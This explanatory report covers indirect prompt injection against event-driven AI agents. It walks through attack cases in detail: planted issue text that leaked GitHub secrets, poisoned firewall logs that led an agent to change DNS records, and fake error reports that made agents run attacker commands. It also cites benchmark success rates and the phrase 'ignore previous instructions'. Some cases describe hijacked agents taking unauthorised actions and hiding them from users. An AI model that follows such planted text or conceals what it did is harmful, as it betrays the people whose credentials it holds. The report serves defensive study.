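# Delegation, trust boundaries and cascading failure in event-driven AI agents

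## What event-driven agents are and where they meet outside input

An event-driven AI agent is a language model with tools that starts work when something happens in a computer system, rather than when a person types a request. The trigger can be a new email, a support ticket, a failed software release or a scheduled time such as midnight. Companies use these agents to sort bug reports, review code, process invoices and investigate faults overnight. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a typical case. When a monitoring tool detects too many errors, it sends the alert text to the agent. The agent compares the error with recent code changes and drafts a fix, which the on-call engineer uses as a starting point.

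Event-driven agents read text that strangers can write. They also hold credentials, the keys and tokens that let software act on someone's behalf, and they often hand parts of a job to other agents. A sentence planted by an outsider, or an agent's own misreading, can pass from agent to agent before any person sees the result.

### Events and how they arrive

CloudEvents, a vendor-neutral specification for event data, defines an event as "a data record expressing an occurrence and its context", where the occurrence is the thing that happened. The program that creates the record is the producer, and a program that receives it and acts on it is a consumer. The record consists of context metadata and data, or payload. The metadata gives an identifier, the source, the type of event and usually a time. The payload holds the substance, such as the sender, subject line and body of an email. The producer's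 software fills in most of the metadata, while the payload often contains words that an outsider chose. Outsiders can also influence the metadata, because one optional field can hold the name of an uploaded file, which the uploader chose.

Software can learn about events by polling, which means regularly asking another system whether anything is new. With a webhook, the owner of the receiving program instead registers a web address and a list of events, and the other system sends a request to that address whenever one of them occurs. GitHub's *About webhooks* gives examples from its software hosting service, such as someone pushing new code, opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or joining a team. GitHub sends a description of the event within moments.

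Larger systems put messaging software between producers and consumers. Under publish/subscribe, every consumer that has subscribed to a kind of event gets its own copy. A queue holds messages for several competing workers and, barring errors, gives each message to one worker when that worker is free. The producer doesn't know which consumers are listening. Microsoft's guide to event-driven architecture describes this as a benefit, because teams can add consumers without changing the producer. With agents, it also creates a risk. The people who built a customer feedback form three years ago may not know that an agent with access to the billing system now subscribes to its events.

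The simplest trigger is a schedule, where the event is a timer running out. Claude Code's scheduled tasks can run hourly, nightly or weekly. Outsiders don't set the schedule, but they may still write what the agent reads when it runs. One of Anthropic's examples is a weeknight task that goes through every issue (a bug report or request) opened since the last run.

Consumers can also cause new events. When an agent posts a comment, closes a ticket or updates a record, another subscriber may react to that change.

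### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent wraps the model in a loop. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the cycle as observing the environment, deciding what to do and executing the action. The action is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as "search orders, customer 1182". Ordinary code around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn.

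*AttriGuard* (2026) puts this in symbols. At step $t$ the agent's context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the actions so far and $O_{1:t-1}$ the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model then samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of it, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. If the output contains tool calls, the loop goes round again. If it contains none, the loop stops, and nothing further happens until the user sends another message.

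Under this formula, everything the agent has read stays in $H_t$, so a web page fetched at step 2 can still affect an action at step 9. The model also receives the task and the observations as one continuous text.

When an event starts the loop, the slot $T_u$ holds some combination of stored instructions and event payload instead of a person's request. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the trigger sends the payload to the agent as a message, which may include both information about the event and instructions for handling it. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the default message for a changed database row is "Use content from Body". The agent then receives the row's contents where a chat agent would receive its user's request.

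### What changes when nobody typed the request

In a chat, the user sees the answer and sometimes the steps, which is a weak safeguard. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes two runs in which a user asked who else was coming to a networking event, while planted text told the agent to email a stranger. Both agents sent the email. One, running on Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, began its reply by saying that it had sent the email, which an attentive user would have found odd. The other listed the participants and did not mention the email. In an unattended run, even the first reply goes into a log that perhaps nobody opens. The run's listed status may not reveal the problem either. In Claude Code's run history, "succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure, and Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to learn whether the work got done.

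Event-driven agents also have no person setting the pace, so runs start as fast as events arrive. Each GitHub event that matches a Claude Code trigger opens a new session, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent runs. Anthropic sets an hourly cap and drops anything above it. A timer that fires every ten minutes, an example Microsoft uses, sends an agent 144 messages a day whether or not anyone needs them.

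The credentials have to be in place beforehand, since nobody is there to log in. Copilot Studio has run event triggers on the credentials of the agent's maker, and Microsoft warns that other people who use the agent may reach data through the maker's access. A Microsoft notice that itelio reproduced announced a public preview, from July 30, 2026, of triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead. Claude Code's scheduled tasks act as their owner, so code changes carry the owner's GitHub name and chat messages come from the owner's linked account. Colleagues see the owner's name on work that the owner may never have looked at.

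The last change favours attackers most, because anyone who can cause the event can start the agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automation when something happens in its repository. One example comes from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opened an issue, the workflow pasted its title and body into an agent's prompt and asked the agent to choose labels. A setting let any GitHub user trigger this, so a stranger could both start the agent and write part of its prompt. Of the 1,033 reusable actions examined, only 21 offered an explicit control over whose activity may invoke them. The total includes 301 actions that do not use a language model, but 21 is still under 3 percent of the remaining 732. Projects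 can also restrict access elsewhere in their workflows.

An attacker who can start the agent at will can also try again. If the first email has no effect, they can send a second one with different wording at any time they choose, even at three in the morning on a public holiday.

### Why text can act as an instruction

SQL injection is an older version of this problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program defines the query's structure separately from the values users supply, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command.

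Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the most likely next token, a word or part of one, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can reduce the danger by training a model to give some text priority or by marking a passage as data, but neither measure builds the separation into the process itself.

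OpenAI's models give developer messages more weight than user messages, so its *Safety in building agents* tells developers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages and pass it through user messages instead. The stated aim is to limit the text's influence, and OpenAI does not promise that this will eliminate it.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the model and only writes something the system will later process. Nearly all the injection that matters for event-driven agents is indirect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to applications putting the developer's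 instructions and third-party data into a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, a component that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The argument concerns guarantees and leaves open how often injection succeeds. Even if a model ignored 999 of every 1,000 planted instructions, its operator would have no assurance that it would ignore the next one.

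The damage a successful injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Microsoft's Defender researchers describe a hypothetical finance agent that starts whenever a message reaches an invoice mailbox. It can write to the customer database, send email and search an internal finance policy file. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden text asking the agent to search for sensitive material and mail it to the sender. Every step would fall within the agent's permissions, so an ordinary access check would not stop the attack. The scenario contains the standard elements of such attacks, though Microsoft uses it to present a product that blocks this one.

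### Trust boundaries, and what a signature proves

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that have different authority or different controllers. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the boundaries around an agent into five types: with its user, with its tools, with the execution of its actions, with other agents, and with the outside environment. In event-driven agents, the user and environment boundaries coincide, because an event's payload arrives where a user's message would but may have been written by anyone.

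Engineers do guard the point where events come in, and the usual guard is easy to overrate. A webhook address is open to the internet, so the receiver has to tell real deliveries from forgeries. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* gives the method. GitHub and the receiver share a secret key $k$. For each delivery GitHub computes

$$s = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k, \text{payload}),$$

a short code that depends on the key and on every character of the payload, and sends it along. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares. A match shows that the delivery came from a holder of the key, in practice GitHub, and that nobody altered it on the way.

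GitHub's signature on an event shows that GitHub sent it and that its contents arrived intact, but not that the text inside is trustworthy. When a stranger opens an issue full of planted instructions, GitHub signs the event exactly as it would sign one from the project's founder. Trusting the content is a separate decision from authenticating the sender, and a system that only authenticates the sender leaves that decision to the model.

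Anthropic's design for starting scheduled tasks from other software separates permission to start a task from permission to instruct it. A request fails without a secret token. Even with a valid token, the text sent with the request reaches the model in a wrapper that labels it untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the task's saved prompt says to. Someone who obtains a leaked token can therefore start the task but can't directly write its instructions. Ordinary code checks the token and accepts or rejects the request, but the label is text that the model has to interpret, so it makes the model less likely to follow untrusted instructions without guaranteeing that it won't.

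### A refund pipeline

From here on, this report uses an invented example of an online shop that handles refunds with three agents and a notifier, normally without any employee involved. When a customer's email arrives, the mail system produces an event that starts the *triage agent*, which works out what the customer wants and passes the case to the *account agent*. The account agent looks up the customer's orders, checks them against the refund policy and, if a refund is due, delegates to the *payments agent*, which holds the credential for the shop's payment provider. Once the refund has gone through, the *notifier* writes to the customer.

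| Boundary | What crosses it | What differs on the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to triage agent | Subject, body, attachments | An outsider wrote the text; the agent acts for the shop |
| Triage agent to account agent | A summary and a task | Only the account agent can open customer records |
| Customer database to account agent | Orders, delivery notes, old messages | The shop runs the database, but customers wrote some of the fields |
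| Account agent to payments agent | Order number, amount, destination | Only the payments agent can move money |
| Payments agent to payment provider | A refund request | Another company controls the far side |
| Notifier to customer | A message about the outcome | Internal information leaves the shop |

Suppose a customer bought a lamp for £40 and a desk for £400 in the same week, and only the lamp qualifies for a refund. Someone could plant a passage in the email, written as a note from the shop's finance staff, saying that the desk refund is approved and needs no further check. If the triage agent writes "refund for desk approved by finance" in its summary, the account agent receives the claim from another agent in the system, with no sign that an outsider made it up.

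Agents can make harmful mistakes without an attacker. The customer writes "please refund my order from last week", the triage agent routes the request, and the account agent misreads the policy and approves the refund. OpenAI lists wrongly offered refunds among the results of hallucination, misunderstanding and ambiguous input. Such mistakes can be hard to tell from attacks later in the chain. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a detection agent that reports a cyberattack when the traffic is harmless. The cause may be a hallucination or an alert that someone injected. Either way, the defence agents downstream accept the report and start shutting down parts of the network.

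The two faults differ at the source. An attacker picks the target and can keep rewording the email until something works. The mistaken email contains nothing hostile, so a filter that looks for planted instructions will pass it. By the fourth boundary in the table, this difference is gone. In both cases, a component that the payments agent normally obeys sends it a well-formed request to send £400.

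## How outside content reaches an agent's instructions

Outside text gets into an agent's context by three main routes. Software can copy fields from an event into the prompt before the model runs. The agent can fetch a document that an outsider wrote or edited. An agent can also read a log that contains something an attacker sent earlier. In the refund pipeline, the mail system puts the customer's email into the triage agent's prompt, and the account agent looks up delivery notes that customers partly wrote. If the shop added an agent to investigate failed payments, that agent would read error logs containing whatever people had typed into the payment form. Coding agents also load certain configuration files as instructions, a weakness that the next section covers.

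### Event fields copied into a prompt

Developers often write an event-driven agent's prompt as a template, which the automation fills in with data from the event. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published in December 2025 by Aikido Security, a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes a case where this went wrong. An agent sorted new issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent.

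The workflow, a file that defines a series of automated steps, first stored each issue's title and body in environment variables. This precaution stopped a stranger's text from running directly as a command. But the workflow then inserted the same text into the model's prompt, in the middle of Google's instructions.

The agent could run only four commands, one to print text and three to view, edit or comment on issues. It also had access to several secrets, including a GitHub token with permission to change issues and pull requests. Aikido's researchers opened an issue that complained about a broken login button and also contained what looked like extra project instructions. The agent followed these instructions and edited the issue to include two of the secrets. In a public repository, anyone could then have read them. The attack needed no connection to an attacker's server because the agent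 could publish the secrets by editing the issue.

Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Aikido says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name, and that only some of the workflows it found had a confirmed exploit.

Email can enter a prompt in the same way. In Microsoft's invoice-mailbox scenario, the finance agent's instructions restrict it to invoice data and basic finance questions, but that restriction is only text in the prompt, like the email. Copilot Studio builds a plan for each event from the tools and files attached to the agent, and an email containing a request to search the finance files can add that search to the plan. Sending the results would also look fairly normal, since the agent normally emails a confirmation to whoever wrote in.

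### From the prompt to a tool, or to a script

Wang and colleagues call this kind of flaw *agentic workflow injection*. Untrusted event text enters an agent's prompt or another input it reads, then influences what the agent or a later step does with the workflow's authority. They distinguish *prompt-to-agent* injection, in which the text steers the agent's use of its own tools, from *prompt-to-script* injection, in which the text influences agent output that ordinary code later acts on.

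The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, which pastes a new issue's text into an agent's prompt, contains both. It runs as two jobs. In the first, the agent returns its chosen labels as a JSON list. In the second, which contains no model, a short script takes the list and runs GitHub's own command to attach each label to the issue.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue whose body contains instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them and uses its tools for something other than labelling, the attack is prompt-to-agent. If the agent only returns the labels the stranger asked for and the script attaches them, the attack is prompt-to-script. In that case the agent may not have used any tools. It wrote text in the expected format, and the script, which trusts the agent, acted on it.

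The harm depends on what the script does with the text. The Codex script takes the issue's number from the event and only adds labels, so the attacker could do little more than mislabel their own issue. The prompt-to-agent path could be worse, but according to Daelman, the Codex action by default refuses to run for users without write access and removes the agent's administrator rights. An attacker needs both protections to be off, and in the simplified labeller that Wang and colleagues print, only the user check is off.

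In an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini action, the model returned issue numbers as well as labels, and a script used both. The script checked that the labels were valid but not that the numbers belonged to the issues under review, so an instruction planted in one issue could change the labels on another.

The other workflow is a GitHub template that summarised new issues. It inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, between single quotation marks. If the summary contained a single quotation mark, the quoted text would end there, and the shell would treat the rest as commands. This is essentially SQL injection, except that the attacker has to get a model to write the dangerous characters. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 with the usual remedy, passing the summary as a variable. However, projects had already copied the old version, and Wang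 and colleagues found it in 93 workflows.

### A search through 13,392 workflows

To find such paths at scale, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a static taint analysis tool that examines code without running it. The tool marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, as *tainted*. It then follows the tainted data from step to step and checks whether it reaches a *sink*, a place where it could do harm. Sinks include an agent's prompt and commands that change the repository.

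Ordinary taint analysis has trouble with a language model, because the output need not contain any of the words that went in. TaintAWI deals with this by a deliberately pessimistic rule:

$$\tau(u) = \top,\; u \in \text{Prompt}(A),\; v \in \text{Output}(A) \;\rightarrow\; \tau(v) = \top$$

Here $A$ is a step that calls a model, $u$ is one of its prompt inputs, $v$ is one of its outputs, and $\tau = \top$ means "tainted". If a stranger can write any part of the prompt, the tool treats everything the model returns as though the stranger might have written it. Without this rule, the tool found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases, and none of the prompt-to-script ones.

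The tool discards a path blocked by an effective guard, such as a check that only project members can start the agent. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, because the model reads it in the same context as the attack.

The researchers examined 1,033 reusable actions, the building blocks from which projects assemble workflows. They found that 453 accepted a prompt, 371 passed on text that a model had written, and only 21 had explicit caller checks. They then collected the workflows that used the actions and ran TaintAWI on them.

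| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows examined, in 10,792 repositories | 13,392 |
| Workflows with a path from outside text to a sink | 881 |
| Flagged, because no effective guard blocked the path | 519 |
| Confirmed exploitable on manual review | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |
| Prioritised for disclosure | 187 |
| Formally reported to maintainers | 85 |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

Other people had already reported the remaining 153 confirmed cases, but the maintainers had not fixed them. For disclosure, the researchers chose repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful run. Because 102 of the 187 offered no private way to report a vulnerability, the researchers asked their maintainers to set one up and held back the details. They had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. Besides the 24 acceptances and fixes, OpenAI and Google each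 acknowledged a report, and Google has changed its example workflow.

"Confirmed exploitable" means only that the researchers read the workflow and judged that an outsider could exploit it under their assumptions. Static analysis can show that a path is open, but not how often a model would follow an instruction that arrived along it. It also can't fully account for conditions outside the code, such as whether the project still runs the workflow or ever supplied the secret that would make an attack worthwhile.

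TaintAWI also misses cases. The researchers checked 400 alerts that four other scanners had raised but TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real. It missed them mainly because it lacked full information about some actions' inputs and outputs, or because scripts were too complicated for it to analyze. The true number of open paths in these workflows is therefore probably above 496, though the number useful to an attacker may be well below that.

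Most of the cases are also similar, since 393 of the 496 use the same action, GitHub's `ai-inference`, which mostly just sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. This explains why 419 cases are prompt-to-script and only 103 are prompt-to-agent, with 26 in both groups. In 429 cases, the outside text comes from an issue's title or body. Most of the paths lead to operations that change something on GitHub, and only four lead to one that sends data over the network. The Gemini case suggests that secrets can still leak without a network operation, because an attacker who can edit a public issue can publish a secret there.

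### Documents the agent fetches

Wang and colleagues recommend that public workflows give the agent only the issue number and let it look up the text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by strangers out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it a step later as a tool result in the same context.

Daelman's tests suggest that keeping outside text out of the prompt does little when the agent has powerful credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code action normally runs only for users with write access, but a setting can open it to everyone. With that setting on, Aikido's researchers could almost always get the agent to leak a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow put no outside text in the prompt and Claude collected it with its own tools.

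Fetching also makes it harder to decide whom to trust, since the person who causes the event may not have written what the agent reads. Microsoft describes an agent that retrieves files from SharePoint, its document-sharing service, summarises them and emails the action items to colleagues. A malicious employee adds instructions for the agent to a document they have permission to edit. When the agent processes the document, it acts as a confused deputy, looking for a file of transactions that it can open but the employee cannot, and trying to email the contents to an outside address.

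Microsoft uses this scenario, like the invoice mailbox, to present a product that blocks the email. The scenario still shows why checking who started the agent is not enough. An honest colleague could ask for the summary weeks after the employee edited the file, and the request would pass every check on the sender.

### Logs and error reports

A firewall log can contain text written by an outsider, because a good log records an attack exactly, including the attacker's words. On August 9, 2026, researchers from Tenet Security demonstrated how to exploit this at the DEF CON security conference. Tenet is a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, so it has a commercial interest in its findings.

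The main target was a website behind Cloudflare, a company that filters and routes web traffic. As SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes it, the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the website a request that the firewall will block. They put planted text in the User-Agent header, the field where a browser normally identifies itself.
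2. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and logs it, including the header.
3. A user asks an agent to review the log. The planted text resembles the output of a security scanner and reports a problem with the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain.
4. The agent "fixes" the problem by changing one DNS record and adding another. The attacker can now receive the company's web and email traffic.

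The firewall did its job, and the log entry was accurate. As with a signed webhook, an authentic record can contain hostile text.

Some accounts confuse two separate results. The coding agent that changed the DNS records in the live demonstration was Cursor, which had permission both to read Cloudflare's data and to change its settings. The 9-in-10 success rate came from Tenet's tests of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most capable model. Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026) distinguishes the two and adds that the tests used the configuration Cloudflare recommends. SC Media reports the rate as 90% but doesn't give the number of attempts, which may have been as few as ten.

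The press also disagrees about how many large companies are exposed. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall*, reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The same article says that 42% of the Fortune 500 run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. These percentages count customers, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* states only that nearly half of the Fortune 500 use each service. A Cloudflare customer is exposed to the DNS attack only if it has connected an agent that can read the log and change the records. SC Media and Le Fil IA report that Tenet counted 48 organisations with such a setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Those 48 setups are potentially susceptible, and none of these accounts describes a criminal using the technique.

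An attacker can also write to some logs without being blocked first. Websites send error reports from their visitors' browsers to monitoring services, so the key that permits a report has to be in the site's public code. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog. An attacker can use one of these keys to plant a fake urgent alert. In Tenet's demonstration, Claude Code responded to such an alert by running the attacker's software.

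Tenet had already shown a version of this in June 2026 with Sentry, an error-tracking service. An attacker uses a site's public Sentry key to submit a fake error report containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent runs the command with the developer's privileges. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, and that some ran the command even though they had been prompted to ignore untrusted data.

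Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on the company's fake errors "in controlled testing". According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, those agents belonged to outside organisations and ran validation code that Tenet had written. An outsider could submit a false error report to any of the 2,388 organisations, but many of them may have no agent reading the reports.

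Sentry responded by adding a content filter. By August, Tenet was arguing that the platforms could not fix the vulnerability themselves, which seems right for the general problem. A monitoring service that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove real evidence, since error messages often contain legitimate instructions.

In all these demonstrations, a person asked the agent to look at the log. An event-driven agent may not need a person to ask, since a monitoring tool can send it the alert text directly, as in Anthropic's on-call example.

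### How often people plant instructions

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the best count of planted instructions in event text. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents can. For example, GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text of an issue receives them. About two thirds of the items came from a complete collection of the issues and pull requests that users opened between June and September 2026. The rest came from an archive that goes back to August 2025 and covers only part of GitHub's activity.

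In a trial on one month of data, searching for typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" produced 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore started with all hidden text, whatever its wording. After they filtered out routine machine markers, 4.9 million items remained. One language model screened these and a stronger one rechecked its positives, which left 13,141. The researchers then removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from the repository's own templates, since GitHub copies a template into every new issue or pull request. Human reviewers examined each of the remaining 5,251 items.

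Human reviewers confirmed 2,281 hidden texts that addressed an AI. Only 43 of these were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items. The models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. The other 11 attacks were in items that the models had put in a milder category.

The attacks are rare, but the average understates the risk for some projects, because vulnerable agents probably never read most of the 142.7 million items and attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had read the workflow first. One attack was meant to make Codex's issue labeller run commands. Another, in July 2026, was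 meant to make an agent in the Gemini CLI repository copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it. However, 11 of the 43 came from a single account, which posted the same issue in its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to star and follow the account.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. The count leaves out instructions in plain view, so it is a minimum even for the items they searched.

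About two thirds of the 2,281 texts were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed an issue and others should skip it. This use grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can comment, including an attacker, can imitate these messages. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 messages of this kind that recorded an approval or a skipped check.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 15,387 instructions planted across the wider web, found by searching for 3,963 typical phrases and validating the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups. Of these, 12,075 came from 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or about 10 per million addresses. The others came from targeted searches, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl, often to deter or identify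 AI crawlers, while comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%. Most of these instructions are therefore quite different from a stranger's attack on a company's agent.

Google (2026) also scanned Common Crawl for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. It mostly found pranks and experiments by website authors. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the attacks appear unsophisticated. These counts all come from public text, so they leave out the private mailboxes, support tickets and firewall logs that many event-driven agents read.

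## How often agents follow planted instructions

Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal in a given test. If a tester sends an agent 1,000 emails with planted instructions and the agent carries out the instructions in 10 of them, the rate is 1%.

A rate per attempt can look reassuring until the attacker tries again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

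$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If the triage agent in the refund pipeline follows 1% of planted instructions, an attacker who sends it 100 hostile emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). If the rate were 0.1%, the attacker would need about 700 emails for an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that in a test from Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth. Some scenarios probably broke easily while others resisted every attempt, so extra attempts helped less than the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because a person who learns from each failure will write a better second email.

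### From fixed test sets to a public competition

The early benchmarks used fixed sets of attacks. InjecAgent (2024) had 1,054 test cases, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks on an agent running GPT-4 succeeded in roughly one case in four. AgentDojo (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in four simulated office-style environments. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that AgentDojo also reports the trade-off between security and utility, meaning the share of legitimate tasks that an agent still completes with a defence in place. Measuring utility matters because an agent could get a perfect security score by doing nothing.

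A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as models improve, so Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a competition that paid people to invent new ones. Several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes supported it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

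In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task and the participant could write in one place, such as the body of an email or a code comment. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The participant controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

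Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, after 12,000 attempts. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

These rates overstate the risk to an event-driven agent in one way and understate it in another. Participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause, advantages most attackers would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates count only attacks that stayed hidden, which makes them too low for an agent whose answers nobody reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action about 16% of the time, and only about half of those cases also passed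 the concealment test. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 performed it 1% to 3% of the time. These rates, which ignore concealment, are more relevant to unattended agents.

An attacker may not need to know which model an agent runs on. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which described the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

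### What the developers report

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from two tests. OpenAI's test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red and measures the average success rate per attempt. The outside test uses 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

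GPT-Red can invent new attacks, but OpenAI also used it to train Astra, so the model had practice against this kind of opponent. People outside OpenAI wrote the Gray Swan attacks, but they did so months before Astra's release and were trying to beat other models. Neither test measures how well Astra would resist skilled people who spent a week attacking it.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026) took figures for adaptive attacks on coding agents from the card for Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. The adaptive-attack test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

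Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* disputes the overall picture, saying that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injection and that Anthropic disclosed this under a reassuring headline. Both accounts may be right, because a model can set a record on one benchmark and do worse than before on another. Anthropic's own summary calls Mythos 5 broadly comparable to its recent predecessors on attacks against agents.

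Dziemian and colleagues also replayed their attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition, so their results provide an outside comparison for Google.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per attempt (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
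| Adaptive attacks on coding agents (Digital Applied) | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Replayed competition attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |

The figures are comparable only within a row. Astra's 8.5% matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, but Astra's figure covers 15 attempts with attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, while Gemini's is a per-attempt rate that includes every participant's failed experiments.

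### Real workflows in throwaway repositories

All the tests described so far put the model in an environment that the testers built. Isbarov and colleagues instead ran real GitHub workflows. For each run, their GitInject software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow and its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then starts the agent as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository. To detect theft, it looks for the stolen token in the repository itself. Some attacks succeed when a reviewer fails to mention a flaw. For those, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict.

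Researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the coding-tool maker Cline. They ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. On GitHub, the attack succeeded in either all five runs of a combination or none. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

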